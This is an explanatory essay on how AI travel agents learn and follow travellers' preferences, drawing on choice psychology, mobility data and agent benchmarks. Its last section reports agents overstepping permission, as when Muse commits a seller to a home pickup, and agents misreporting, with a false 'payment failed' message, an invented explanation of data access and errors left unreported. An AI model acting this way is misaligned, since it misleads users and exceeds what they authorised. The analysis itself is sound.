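Suppose two travellers like beaches and mountains equally well and differ only in how soon they want to repeat the same kind of trip. The one who waits longer looks like someone who seeks variety, and the other looks like a creature of habit. The dates of past trips therefore matter as much as the destinations. A traveller who loves the beach may not want to go back a month after her last beach holiday.

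McAlister's model tracks attributes, such as sea or mountain air, as well as whole products. A second seaside town may therefore give little relief to someone who is tired of beaches. If she visits two seaside towns and then a mountain village, the agent can't tell from those three bookings whether she wanted a new place or just a break from beaches.

She may also have switched for an unrelated reason, such as a cheap fare or a friend's turn to choose. *Patterns of brand choice when consumers follow a dynamic satiation process* proposes a way to estimate McAlister's model from purchase data, and its subtitle raises the question of when switching indicates satiation. *A Model of Stochastic Variety-Seeking* goes further by letting the desire for variety differ between people and from one purchase to the next. This model is equivalent to a random-utility model, so an agent could in principle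 add satiation to the logit formula it uses for flights. But a family may choose only one summer holiday a year, whereas shoppers choose a yogurt every week, and five or ten choices are far too few to estimate how quickly satiation fades.

### Why people plan more variety than they want

Travellers could make up for the lack of data by telling the agent what they will want, but experiments on snacks give some reason for caution about their answers. In Itamar Simonson's *The Effect of Purchase Quantity and Timing on Variety-Seeking Behavior* (1990), people chose three snacks to eat on three different days. 64% picked three different snacks when they chose all three in advance, compared with only 9% when they chose each snack on the day.

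Read and Loewenstein repeated the experiment in *Diversification Bias* (1995) with 378 students, who chose from six snacks for three weekly classes. Among students who planned ahead, 45% chose three different snacks, compared with 8% of those who chose week by week. In the later weeks, the researchers asked the planners whether they would now prefer something else. Of the 37 who changed their minds at least once, 31 wanted less variety than they had planned.

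People who plan ahead might reasonably choose variety because they don't know what they will like. To test this, Read and Loewenstein let some students taste all the snacks before planning. Tasting made no significant difference to how much variety they chose. Reminding the week-by-week group of what they had already eaten didn't lead them to choose more variety either, so they had not simply forgotten a plan to vary their snacks.

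Read and Loewenstein concluded that two mental habits explained most of the effect. People mentally shorten the time between occasions, so they expect to be tired of a favourite long after they would have recovered. They also treat choices made together as a set, and tend to feel that a set should be varied. On Halloween, the researchers offered children two similar kinds of chocolate bar. All 13 children who took two bars from one house took one of each. Of the 25 who took one bar from each of two neighbouring houses, only 12 ended up with one of each.

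The first habit can change a holiday plan. In the example above, the traveller who recovers quickly has a fifth of her stock left after a year, so next summer she will rate the beach at 9 and the mountains at 8. Suppose she plans both summers today and imagines the year between them as six months. She then expects to have about 45% of her stock left and to rate the beach at 7.8, so she books the mountains for next summer, even though she will prefer the beach when it comes.

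Read and Loewenstein also asked people to imagine two weekend trips, one to friends and one to an aunt they disliked. When the first question was about trips six months apart, 75% wanted to visit the aunt first, compared with 39% when they had already considered trips a week apart, apparently because the contrast made them notice how long six months is. A similar contrast led people to choose less variety in snacks. An agent could therefore state the interval, for example "this would be 14 months after your last week there". It may also do better to ask what a traveller expects to want next summer than to ask for a three-year plan, since students who only predicted their later snacks chose less variety than those who had to commit.

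All this evidence comes from cheap snacks and imaginary visits. Three snacks eaten a week apart have little to do with one another, but the parts of a holiday are related. Someone who eats seafood on Monday may well want something else on Tuesday, and a museum is best saved for a day too wet for the beach. Read and Loewenstein accept that it is usually better to make related choices together. So it makes sense for an agent to plan the days of one trip as a whole, but wait until next year to choose next year's destination unless booking early saves a lot of money.

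The way an agent presents choices can also affect how much variety a traveller chooses. *Bundle Selection and Variety Seeking* compares people who build a bundle item by item with people who choose a ready-made one. Suppose a trip has three stops, each of which can be a city or a beach. A traveller who picks stop by stop has eight possible combinations, six of which mix cities and beaches. If the agent instead offers four packages, with between none and three beach stops, only half are mixed. The study found that this difference most affects people who like the options about equally. A varied itinerary in their records may therefore reflect how the website presented the options more than their taste.

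### Repeats that turn out better than expected

People also underrate going back. *Enjoy It Again* (O'Brien, 2019) reports seven studies with 3,356 participants. In the first three, everyone visited a museum exhibit, watched a film or played a video game. Some then predicted how much they would enjoy doing it again, while others did it again and rated it. Those who repeated the activity enjoyed it more than the others had expected to, even when their enjoyment had fallen since the first time. People who went round the museum exhibit twice enjoyed both visits equally, according to Chicago Booth, O'Brien's business school.

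In one study closer to travel, participants watched a short virtual walking tour of a city, then chose between seeing it again and touring a new city. According to Chicago Booth's summary, 92% chose the new city, and most were willing to give up some of their participation payment, 12% on average, to avoid the repeat. In O'Brien's last two studies, people paid to avoid repeats that would have been as enjoyable as the new option in one study and more enjoyable in the other.

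O'Brien's explanation is that people who have done something once think they have seen all of it, and forget how much they missed. The error was larger for more complex activities. A town is more complex than an exhibit, so travellers may misjudge it by more. But O'Brien tested short activities that people repeated soon afterwards, and wasting an hour in a museum matters far less than wasting a week of annual leave. He also told The Citizen, in *You’re more likely to enjoy something the second time around, study finds*, that in many cases the new option really is better.

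These results make a family's answer to the direct question about the seaside town weaker evidence of whether they love it. Suppose only 60% of families who love the town, instead of 90%, say they would go back, because some expect a repeat to be dull. A no then lowers the probability that a family loves the town from 50% to 36%, rather than to 13%. When a traveller asks for somewhere new, an agent can add one familiar option and mention something she hasn't done there, but it isn't entitled to overrule her.

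### Returners and explorers in location data

Phones and cars record where people go, so researchers don't have to ask them. For *Returners and explorers dichotomy in human mobility* (2015), Pappalardo, Simini and colleagues studied three months of calls by 67,000 customers of a European phone company and one month of journeys by about 46,000 cars in central Italy. They calculated each person's radius of gyration, a measure of how widely someone's movements spread around their average position, with more weight given to places where they went often or stayed longer. Then they recalculated it using only the places each person visited most often.

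If two places account for most of the spread, the person is a "two-returner", who travels mainly between places such as home and work. If they account for only a small part of it, the person is a "two-explorer". Most people fell fairly clearly into one group or the other.

The labels are a misleading guide to holidays. Suppose the parents of the seaside family spend 60% of the year at home, 36% at a workplace 10 kilometres away, and 4%, or about two weeks, in the seaside town 200 kilometres away in the same direction. Their radius of gyration is about 39 kilometres for all three places but only 5 kilometres for home and work, so the method classes them as two-explorers even though they have gone to the same town every summer. If the method counts three places, it classes them as returners.

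Pappalardo and colleagues report that explorers gradually turn into returners as the method counts more places, and that the two groups were equal in size in the phone data at four places. The length of the record also matters. *Human Mobility* (2017), a review of the field, notes that the average radius of gyration keeps growing slowly over time. *Mobility Behavior Evolution During Extended Emergencies* (2025) found that returners were the majority over 14 days once the method counted four places. It also repeated the comparison over periods of up to eight weeks, though even that could miss a family's only holiday of the year.

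Gaps in the data tend to make people look settled. The car records always contained more returners than explorers, and Pappalardo and colleagues suggest this is because car records leave out long trips by train or plane. A travel agent that sees only the bookings made through its own service has the same problem, since a customer who books her adventurous trips elsewhere will seem to go only to her parents' town.

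Outside events can also alter the record. *Returners and explorers dichotomy in the face of natural hazards* tracked both groups before and during a hurricane. Explorers tended to travel farther from home than returners before the hurricane, but during it both groups made many more trips of 160 to 200 kilometres, and the gap between them narrowed. A program that used only distances might mistake those trips for a new interest in travel.

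Pappalardo and colleagues also built a model of how people move, in which a person who returns is drawn to places that matter in her own history and a person who explores is drawn to places that are popular with everyone. An agent has much the same information. It can use a traveller's own record to suggest somewhere familiar, but to suggest somewhere new it has to rely largely on what other people like, so it may suggest the same crowded cities it offers everyone else.

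### How a recommender confirms its own guesses

An agent that makes repeated suggestions has to balance exploitation (picking the option that looks best from what it already knows) against exploration (trying something less certain to learn more). Suppose a family's usual town is worth 7 to them every year, and an untried town is equally likely to be worth 4 or 9. The new town is worth 6.5 on average, so the usual one is the better choice for a single holiday.

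With two summers ahead, it becomes better to try the new town first, because the family can return if it turns out to be a 9 and go back to the usual one if it is a 4. The second summer is then worth 8 on average, which makes 14.5 over the two years, against 14 for going to the usual town both times. Over five summers, the totals are 38.5 and 35. A couple planning their last holiday before a baby arrives therefore have less reason to try somewhere new than a couple who expect to take many more.

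An agent that only exploits can end up with data that seem to confirm its guesses. Suppose a traveller likes new and familiar places equally, but the agent has guessed that she prefers familiar ones, so nine of the ten options on each list are familiar. Because she favours neither kind, about nine of her next ten bookings will be familiar. The agent concludes that its guess was correct and drops the last unfamiliar option. After that, she can show that the guess was wrong only by complaining or searching elsewhere.

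The agent can correct for this using its record of what she saw, by dividing the number of bookings of each kind by that kind's share of the list. Nine familiar bookings divided by 0.9 gives 10, and one new booking divided by 0.1 also gives 10, so the corrected record shows no preference. The correction is unreliable when it rests on a single booking, and it fails once the agent stops showing new places, because she then has no chance to book one.

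Exploration therefore has to continue, but it shouldn't put the traveller's holiday at risk. An agent can learn from options that she looks at and turns down, which takes her a few seconds, whereas an experimental booking could use up her only free week. It could show the seaside family one unfamiliar town each year, with the same August dates and the same total price as their usual one. Suppose they would choose the usual town over such an alternative 80% of the time if they love it, and half the time if only dates and money kept them there. Choosing the usual town over the alternative five summers in a row would then raise the probability that they love it from 50% to 91%.

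## How well do current agents find out and follow preferences?

Researchers measure AI travel agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks and scoring rules for comparing systems. The first travel benchmark tested whether a plan followed the traveller's explicit instructions, and the best systems now pass it almost every time. Later benchmarks also test whether an agent finds out what the traveller has left unsaid, and whether its plan suits her. Even the best systems often fail at these tasks.

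### Plans that meet explicit constraints

TravelPlanner, published by Jian Xie and colleagues in 2024, gave an agent a written request and search tools. The agent had to produce an itinerary that met the stated constraints, such as a budget, and followed common sense. The request included every preference that counted towards the score, so the agent never had to ask the traveller anything.

*Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that planners in which a language model turns the request into formal rules for a solver soon mastered the test. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites pass rates above 97% for these methods. This approach works when a request states everything precisely, but it did badly on the Trip.com requests that travellers wrote in their own words.

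Language models without a solver or other tools still have trouble keeping to a budget. *TravelEval* (Chen, Hu et al., 2026) tested seven models on 1,150 requests for trips in ten Chinese cities. Each stayed within budget in less than 40% of its plans. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model overall, did so in 31%, while a conventional program that the researchers designed to put the budget first did so in 92%. A tool-using agent built on a slightly newer Claude model stayed within budget in 57% of its plans, but in only 28% on the hardest requests, which had three or four preferences and sometimes a tight budget. As requests included more preferences, all the models also got worse at providing the lodging, transport and food the traveller had asked for.

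### Drawing out preferences from hints

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the traveller doesn't begin with a full list of wishes. The agents talked to a simulated user, a language model (GPT-4o) playing the traveller. At the start, the agent learned only the basic facts of the trip and which parts it had to arrange, such as a flight and a hotel. When the agent asked about the right subject, the simulated user hinted at a preference without stating it directly. For example, a traveller who wanted a nonstop flight might say that her schedule was packed and she liked to keep her time in transit short. If the agent made no progress for several turns, the simulated user volunteered a hint at random.

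In each of up to 20 turns, the agent could talk to the user, search, or recommend an option. A successful hotel search, for example, returned one best option, three correct ones, ten that failed to meet at least one preference, and five that were incomplete or irrelevant. The best option satisfied every preference at the lowest cost.

On average, the 11 models gave an answer that satisfied every preference about 20% of the time, roughly as often as an agent picking at random from the search results would. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because the researchers deliberately corrupted some searches, and an agent whose search failed had no results to pick from. However, the 20% applies to each part of a trip separately, and every test trip had at least two parts. GPT-4o, the most accurate model, was right 36% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would get both the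 flight and the hotel right on 13% of trips.

Qian and colleagues also ran a version in which the agent could recommend several options for each part of the trip and received credit for the best of them. The results for the three strongest models were:

| Model | Correct with one answer | Correct with several answers | Preferences drawn out by asking, one answer | Preferences drawn out by asking, several answers |
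|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.1% | 72.5% | 24.1% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.8% | 68.5% | 23.9% | 28.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 31.8% | 61.9% | 26.3% | 30.7% |

GPT-4o's accuracy doubled although it learned about half as much about the user, so it must have gained mainly by covering more of the list. This can work for an agent that only suggests hotels, since the traveller will recognise the one she wants, but it doesn't help an agent that has to book one room.

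According to the paper's summary, even the best models drew out fewer than 30% of preferences by asking. This is true when the agent could give only one answer, but Claude 4 Sonnet slightly exceeded 30% when it could give several. The paper's text gives the size of the test as 417 cases, but its table lists 118 easy, 201 medium and 152 hard ones, which add up to 471. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same team, also gives 471, so 417 is probably a typo for 471.

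Poor questions explain much of the result. When allowed only one answer, the strongest models searched correctly about 75% to 80% of the time, but no model drew out a preference with much more than a third of its messages to the user. The rest were too vague or off the subject. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked fairly good questions but too few, and drew out only 11% of preferences. Allowing longer conversations didn't reliably help, because many models repeated themselves or wandered off the subject. Qian and colleagues saw many models guess early, and rarely saw one ask too much.

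Models also didn't always use the preferences they learned. Claude 4 Sonnet drew out the most preferences but chose worse options than GPT-4o. Tsvilodub and colleagues found a similar gap in a Gemma model. Models had particular trouble when several preferences applied to the same part of a trip, so four preferences about one hotel were harder to satisfy than two about a hotel and two about a flight.

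### Following a profile through a changing trip

An agent can know a traveller's preferences from the start and still plan a trip that doesn't suit her. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trip+* with 18 models, 153 dialogues and 570 user turns. They gave each agent the traveller's profile, which might describe a honeymoon couple or an older person who likes a slow pace, and withheld only the scoring rules. Each agent had 11 search tools covering 40 Chinese cities and had to write an itinerary with a start and end time for every activity.

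The traveller's situation changed during the conversation. She might add a child to the party, set a new budget or report rain, and the agent had to revise the plan without losing track of her earlier requests. At each turn it had three possible responses:

- It could write a complete plan, which was correct for most turns.
- It could ask for clarification if something essential was missing. For example, a traveller might say "change the restaurant" without saying which meal she meant.
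- It could report that no solution existed. This was correct only if her constraints were clear, she had allowed such an answer, and the search results proved that no plan could work. For example, every route on her fixed date might cost more than her budget.

If the agent chose the wrong response, the researchers recorded an error and did not score the quality of any plan it wrote. Otherwise they checked whether the plan was feasible, what share of the traveller's explicit constraints it met, and how well it matched the preferences in her profile. Four language models then judged how the trip would feel to her, activity by activity. All scores run from 0 to 1.

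| Model | Right kind of response | Constraints met | Preferences matched | Simulated experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.52 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the strongest model overall, scored 0.90 on constraints and 0.64 on preferences. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the first is the share of constraints that the plan met, while the second averages marks of 1, 0.5 and 0, so a plan that half satisfied every preference would score 0.5. The gap is still large, and the ranking of models changes by measure. Gemma 4 31B, a small model, was the best at choosing the right kind of response but one of the worst at matching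 preferences. Qwen 3.6 27B matched preferences best, but the researchers scored fewer of its plans because it chose the wrong response so often.

Gemini scored at least 0.95 on facts it could copy from the request (dates, hotels, party size and budget). It scored lower when it had to turn a requirement into a particular choice, with 0.84 for restaurants, 0.82 for transport and 0.81 for attractions.

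Pace was its worst problem. Its score for comfort and pace was 0.39, and although it had the traveller's profile, 99% of its valid plans had some pace problem, such as an overfull day, too little rest or a tight connection. A plan for someone who wanted a relaxed trip, for example, was supposed to have at most three attractions a day, days of no more than ten hours, and a period of rest. Chen and colleagues chose these limits themselves and acknowledge that nobody has calibrated them against real travellers' satisfaction. The 99% includes plans with only one such problem, so the 0.39 is a better guide to how bad the plans were.

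The scores for simulated experience are harder to interpret because all 18 models scored between 0.48 and 0.52. A score of 0.5 corresponds to 3 on the judges' five-point scale, which for physical comfort means acceptable but visibly tiring. The models may all plan equally tiring trips, or the judges may tend to choose the middle of the scale.

Gemini also had trouble with ambiguous requests. In the dialogues about unclear or conflicting requests, it chose the right kind of response only 77% of the time at the ambiguous second turn. That rate recovered once the traveller explained what she meant, but Gemini's score for carrying out her latest request reached only 0.72. In the longest dialogues, of five turns, an ambiguous third turn cut that score to 0.41.

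When weather or closures disrupted the trip, Gemini chose the right kind of response 90% of the time, but its score for making the necessary changes fell to 0.60 and its score for preserving earlier requests fell to 0.77. For example, an agent could respond to rain by replacing a boat trip with an indoor activity, but choose a venue with stairs that the traveller's father can't climb.

Extra searching didn't reliably help. When building the first itinerary, Kimi and DeepSeek made more calls to the language model and its tools than Gemini did, but Gemini's plans scored higher.

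### Recognising requests that can't be met

TravelBench, the benchmark in *Beyond Itinerary Planning*, uses real people's requests from four months of logs at Amap, Alibaba's map service. The requests range from finding a place nearby to planning a whole itinerary. Cheng and colleagues divided them into 500 that an agent could handle without asking questions, 500 that needed a conversation, and 100 that it couldn't fulfil.

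In the conversations, a simulated user had a profile of implicit travel preferences, which the agent could learn only by asking. Another language model then marked each conversation on the agent's reasoning, use of search results, presentation and questions, and the researchers deducted points for errors in using tools. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 83 out of 100, GPT-5.1 scored 71, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 36. These marks measure the quality of the whole conversation, so an agent could earn a good mark without discovering every preference. That makes them hard to compare with the UserBench results, which look much worse.

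The way the researchers sorted the requests may also have made the test easier. They ran two models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, three times each on every request that could be met. A request went into the conversation group only if the models asked a question in all six runs, and into the group without questions if they asked none in at least four. Requests where an agent ought to ask but current models usually don't could therefore have ended up in the group that supposedly needed no questions. Human reviewers agreed with 97% of 100 sampled labels in that group, which suggests such cases were rare.

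The agent couldn't fulfil 100 of the requests, either because it lacked a necessary tool or piece of information or because the request had no clear purpose. It had instructions to stop as soon as it recognised the problem. GPT-4.1 recognised 35% of these requests. DeepSeek-V3.2, which had the best scores for conversation, recognised only 51%, while an earlier version of Kimi K2, which scored only 50 on the conversations, recognised 94%. A high rate isn't enough to show good judgment, since an agent that gave up on every request would score 100% on this part of the test.

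When the researchers were building the test, GPT-5.1, Qwen-Plus and a large Qwen3 model labelled all 100 of these requests as impossible. When the same models later worked as agents, they stopped on only 80%, 84% and 52% of them, respectively. So a model may recognise that a request is impossible when asked directly, but still try to fulfil it when its job is to plan a trip. A developer might be able to reduce this failure by adding a separate check before the agent starts work.

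### Travellers who disagree

Most benchmarks have one traveller, but people usually travel with family or friends who want different things. GroupTravelBench, by Cheng and colleagues, has 650 tasks in which one agent plans a trip in a group chat with two to six people. Each simulated user with preferences has a private list of things they must have, would prefer, would rather avoid or refuse to accept. About 77% of the tasks contain at least one conflict.

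Each simulated user begins by mentioning one to three preferences, then speaks only when the agent addresses them or a plan violates one of their strong preferences. When two users disagree, the agent can ask one of them to compromise, or it can split the group for part of the trip, which lowers its score. Suppose the Boston traveller goes to Lisbon with her sister, who wants to spend the week on a beach. The agent could ask one of them to give way, or send them to different places on Thursday and have them meet for dinner.

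DeepSeek-V4-Pro collected 64% of the group's preferences, and none of the other eight models collected more than 31%. The fairness measure is the least satisfied person's score divided by the most satisfied person's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also did best on this measure, with 54%, so the least satisfied person typically got about half as much from its plan as the most satisfied.

No model in GroupTravelBench produced a valid plan more than 12% of the time. This can't be compared directly with Gemini's feasibility score of 0.88 in Trip+, because Trip+ gives a plan partial credit for each check it passes, while GroupTravelBench requires it to pass all nine checks on transport, lodging, scheduling and costs. If a plan had an independent 88% chance of passing each of nine checks, it would pass them all 32% of the time. The strict count is closer to what matters to a traveller when an error means a missed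 train, but it is too harsh when the plan has just left out a cost.

GPT-5.1 received 85 out of 100 from the language model that judged the conversations, although only 1% of its plans were valid. The two results are compatible because the judge had instructions to ignore problems that the nine checks covered. A family could therefore have a pleasant and apparently competent conversation with an agent and still receive a plan that doesn't work. Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 without extended reasoning, which they allowed most of the other models to use. Each agent could also submit only one final plan, whereas a family would probably notice some of the mistakes and ask for a new version.

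### How far simulated travellers resemble real ones

Simulated users make it easy to repeat the same conversation with many agents, but they can make an agent look either worse or better than it would with real people. The simulated travellers in UserBench only hint at what they want, while a real person who wants a nonstop flight will often say so. People also correct an agent that has misunderstood them. In *UserRL*, Qian and colleagues trained small models with simulated users, including the travellers from UserBench, and then tested them with real people. They reported that the models could do better with real people, who naturally offer helpful guidance.

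In another way, simulated users are too easy, because each one has a fixed set of preferences and is supposed to answer accordingly. Real travellers may not know what they want until they see the options, and they may choose against their stated preferences, as many did in Qiu and colleagues' experiment. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the artificial requests in Trip+ lack the disorder of natural conversation. An agent that did well on these tests could still fail with a traveller who changes her mind, forgets to mention her son's allergy or answers a question about hotels by describing her last holiday.

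The travellers' profiles are at least partly invented as well. Trip+ uses 11 templates, so its results may not apply to people who fit none of them. TravelBench starts with real customers' preferences, but to protect their privacy a language model generalised them and then invented details such as gender and family structure. GroupTravelBench draws on 3,718 real profiles, but a language model wrote each group's detailed preferences. All three, like TravelEval, use places in China, and none shows much about how an agent would handle a trip involving visas or several currencies.

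Language models also act as judges, and researchers have compared their scores with human judgment. In TravelBench, the judge's scores for conversations differed from those of human reviewers by an average of 0.52 points on a five-point scale, about as much as the reviewers differed from one another (0.48). In Trip+, human reviewers found 93% of the judges' scores and explanations consistent with the itinerary and the scoring guide. In one of the errors they caught, a judge had treated an activity at 9:02 a.m. as an early start. However, the reviewers checked whether the judges had applied the guide correctly. Nobody took the trips, so we don't know whether the plans that the judges called exhausting would have exhausted the travellers.

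The results are also going out of date quickly. The models in UserBench date from 2025 or earlier, and the newest ones in Trip+ and GroupTravelBench came out in the spring of 2026. Developers have since replaced many of them, and newer models may do considerably better. The low scores are therefore better evidence of which skills are difficult than of how often an agent would fail today. In Trip+, old and new models, both large and small, did well on explicit constraints and less well on personal fit, so this pattern is more likely to last than any particular score.

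### Two journalists' tests

Journalists have tested commercial agents with real requests, but usually only once, so their results can reveal a fault but not how common it is. A writer for Afar asked Google's Gemini agent for a nonstop flight from any airport near Washington to Cancún on particular dates, with rules about bags. After 21 minutes of clicking through Google Flights, the agent found a JetBlue flight for $767. Given the same requirements, Google's AI Mode found a flight for $138 less in under ten seconds. Meta's Muse found the same lower fare in three minutes.

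The Gemini agent may have missed the cheaper fare because it worked through menus one page at a time, but one search isn't enough to establish the cause. It is also unclear from the article whether the cheaper flight was nonstop. One option Muse described had a tight layover, which would have broken the original request. If the cheaper flight also had a stop, Gemini followed the writer's instructions more faithfully than the price suggests.

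The second test exposed a clearer mistake. The Business Times' *Last to board* recounts how a reporter in Bengaluru asked Tara, the assistant of the Indian travel company ixigo, to plan a trip to a financial-technology festival in Mumbai. The reporter wanted to attend the first two days, stay near the venue and spend no more than 50,000 rupees (about $523) in total. Tara showed flights that left a week before the festival.

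The reporter had given the dates indirectly, by naming the event. Rajnish Kumar, ixigo's co-chief executive, admitted that Tara should have looked them up. He said the company had restricted it to certain sources, such as Google's database of places and some travel-related web searches, because an assistant with more tools behaves less predictably. That is a reasonable precaution, but Tara could still have asked the reporter for the dates.

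Tara also had no good way to apply the spending cap. It showed hotels only after the reporter had booked a flight, so the reporter had to pay for the flight before finding out whether the rest of the budget would cover a room near the venue.

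## What goes wrong when an agent acts on a guess?

An agent acting for a traveller commonly goes wrong in seven ways. It may infer something false about the traveller, rely on outdated information, apply a habit from work trips to a family holiday, or treat a preference as a constraint. It may also take permission for a task as permission for every step, make an error while carrying out a sound decision, or give a false report of what it did.

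### Misreading the traveller

Suppose a traveller's email contains an invitation to a wedding in Porto, and her calendar for that weekend is empty. The agent infers that she is going and buys a ticket. But she has already told the bride by phone that she can't come. The agent had real evidence for its guess, but no access to that call.

An agent can also act on an inference that used to be correct. One traveller flew from Boston for six years and moved to Chicago in March. In April she asks for a cheap flight to Lisbon, and the agent books one from Boston because she has dozens of past bookings from there and none yet from Chicago. A long history makes this error more likely because it makes the agent more confident in the old answer. Stored facts go out of date too. If the agent fills in the surname she used before her marriage, her ticket may not match her passport.

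Some habits are current but apply to a different kind of trip. A consultant who flies every week may always take the 6 a.m. departure, carry only hand luggage and allow 40 minutes to change planes. Her agent follows the same pattern when it books a holiday for her, her husband and their two small children. With a pushchair and three suitcases, the family misses the connection. The agent was right about how she travels for work, but it should have taken into account that this booking was for four people.

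If the agent records the Boston traveller's dislike of connections as a constraint, it discards every flight with a stop. Suppose the only nonstop flight on her dates costs $900, a flight through Madrid costs $580, and five nights in a hotel cost $650. The nonstop trip comes to $1,550, over her $1,400 cap, and the trip through Madrid comes to $1,230. The agent tells her that nothing fits her budget, and she stays home. She can't spot the mistake because she never saw the Madrid flight.

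### Permission for a task and approval of each step

A traveller tells her agent to "sort out the hotel", meaning that it should arrange a late check-in. The agent instead books a cheaper, nonrefundable room elsewhere and cancels the original. It could describe both steps as part of the task, but she would have refused them. Mint drew the same distinction in its coverage of Muse: someone who authorises an agent to run a conversation hasn't approved every decision it makes along the way.

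Mint was writing about the sale of a second-hand keyboard. In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a technology YouTuber in Toronto, let Muse handle his listings on Facebook Marketplace. He was asking 15 Canadian dollars for the keyboard. According to NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*, which described the screenshots Robb posted, a buyer arranged to collect it that night between 8 and 10 p.m. The buyer reached Robb's building at about 9:15 and sent several messages. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was out. He left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* reported that he had driven 30 minutes to get there.

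Muse apologised to the buyer in Robb's name before telling Robb what had happened, according to Smartmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*. The reported times of the visit are probably right. They come from Muse's own message to Robb, which would be weak evidence alone, but the Guardian reviewed messages from the exchange and reported a wait of about 20 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026).

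It was harder to establish whether Muse had permission. Robb at first alleged that Muse had shared his address and accepted a "lowball price" without his approval. David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, replied that Meta had looked into similar reports and consistently found that Muse had followed instructions and asked for permission. Robb rejected that explanation, according to Infobae's *Muse, la IA de Meta, filtra la dirección de un youtuber* (2026). Sood (2026) pointed out in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Singleton's reply didn't explain what had happened to Robb, and that Robb's screenshots couldn't show whether Muse had exceeded its permission.

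Robb and Meta settled part of the dispute by going through the records together. Smartmania reported that Muse had offered Robb a choice between one-time and permanent permission to send Marketplace messages, and that he had chosen "Allow Always". The permission covered a reply template containing his address, which he had entered as the pickup location. Singleton said Meta's review had found "no breach of privacy controls". Robb still objected to how much the permission covered, because he had expected Muse to ask again before it accepted an offer or invited someone to his building. He said Meta intended to make the prompt clearer.

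These accounts explain how the buyer got the address, but not why Muse accepted less than the asking price. Robb and Meta may both be right, because Muse may have stayed within its permission as Meta defined it without Robb ever knowingly agreeing to the visit. Permission to send messages is broader than it looks, because a message can contain a promise. Arntz (2026) warned in *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home* that an agent may treat permission to reply automatically as permission to share sensitive information or to commit its user to a meeting. On a holiday-rental site, an agent allowed to answer hosts could promise that a traveller will arrive by eight, or agree to a fee for early check-in.

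Meta had said at Muse's launch that users could limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Robb wanted Muse to answer questions about the keyboard freely but check with him before making a commitment. None of Meta's limits quite fits that, because whether Muse should check depends on what a message says, and all the messages about the keyboard belonged to the same task and went through the same service.

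The buyer also lost an evening, and he had never given Muse permission. He couldn't reliably tell which messages came from a person and which from software, so Robb suggested that Meta label automatic replies "Sent By Muse". The two men cleared up the misunderstanding, and the buyer later came back and bought something else.

### Execution errors and false reports

An execution error occurs when the agent makes a sound decision but carries it out badly. For example, it might choose the right flight but click the 15th instead of the 16th in the website's calendar. Shortly before Muse's launch, a Meta employee who used it to watch for tickets that sell out quickly reported that it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes and ignored other errors without alerting the user (BOL News, *Meta launches AI agent that can send emails, make payments*, retelling a Reuters report). Failing to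 report an error may do more harm than the error itself, because a traveller who thinks her agent is still looking for a seat won't look for one herself.

A false report can make any other error worse, because the traveller relies on it to decide what to do next. If the agent says it has cancelled a room when it hasn't, she books another and pays for both.

A journalist for The Information nearly paid for two rooms that September and wrote about it in *Meta's Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414*. The details here come from a French summary, Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026). They are less certain than those of Robb's case because AI agents write Le Fil IA's articles, and the site publishes them before a person has read them.

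According to the summary, the journalist tried to book two nights at a Marriott in Santa Monica, California, and supplied card details through a process involving Stripe and Chase. Muse displayed a message that the transaction had failed and that it had not charged the card, but the payment had gone through. When the journalist produced a screenshot of the charge, Muse supplied a Marriott confirmation number. But it had booked the same stay twice, and hotel staff had to cancel one booking to spare the journalist another $408 plus taxes and fees.

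The Information's headline confirms that Muse almost cost the journalist $414. The $408 hotel bill in Le Fil IA's summary doesn't quite match, since taxes and fees on that amount in California would normally come to far more than $6. The summary includes no response from Meta and doesn't explain the second booking.

One possible cause is a retry. If a payment goes through but the confirmation page fails to load, an agent may treat the purchase as failed and start again. Payment systems can prevent double charges by giving each purchase a unique reference and ignoring repeats, but a booking restarted from the beginning may get a new reference. Whatever happened in Santa Monica, the accurate message would have been that the payment status was unknown. A traveller who believed Muse's false message might have booked a third room herself.

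Agents can also give false explanations of how they did something. *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* (Tom's Hardware) reported that Muse had suggested an article to Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., based on a private text conversation that he said he had never allowed it to read. When he asked how it had got the information, Muse answered that its Mac app could read incoming notifications but that it had no access to his message history. Aten then found what looked like evidence that it was copying his whole message database. Meta denied that Muse had read his messages without consent.

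Reece (2026), a software developer, tested the claim in *Muse privacy and trust* by writing code that tried to open the same database on his own Mac. The operating system blocked it, as it does unless the user has granted full disk access. Reece was fairly confident that Muse couldn't read the messages without permission, but he also concluded that it had made up its first explanation.

A language model with no record of its actions may make up a plausible answer when a user asks why it did something. A traveller who wants to know whether her agent has cancelled a room should therefore check with the hotel.

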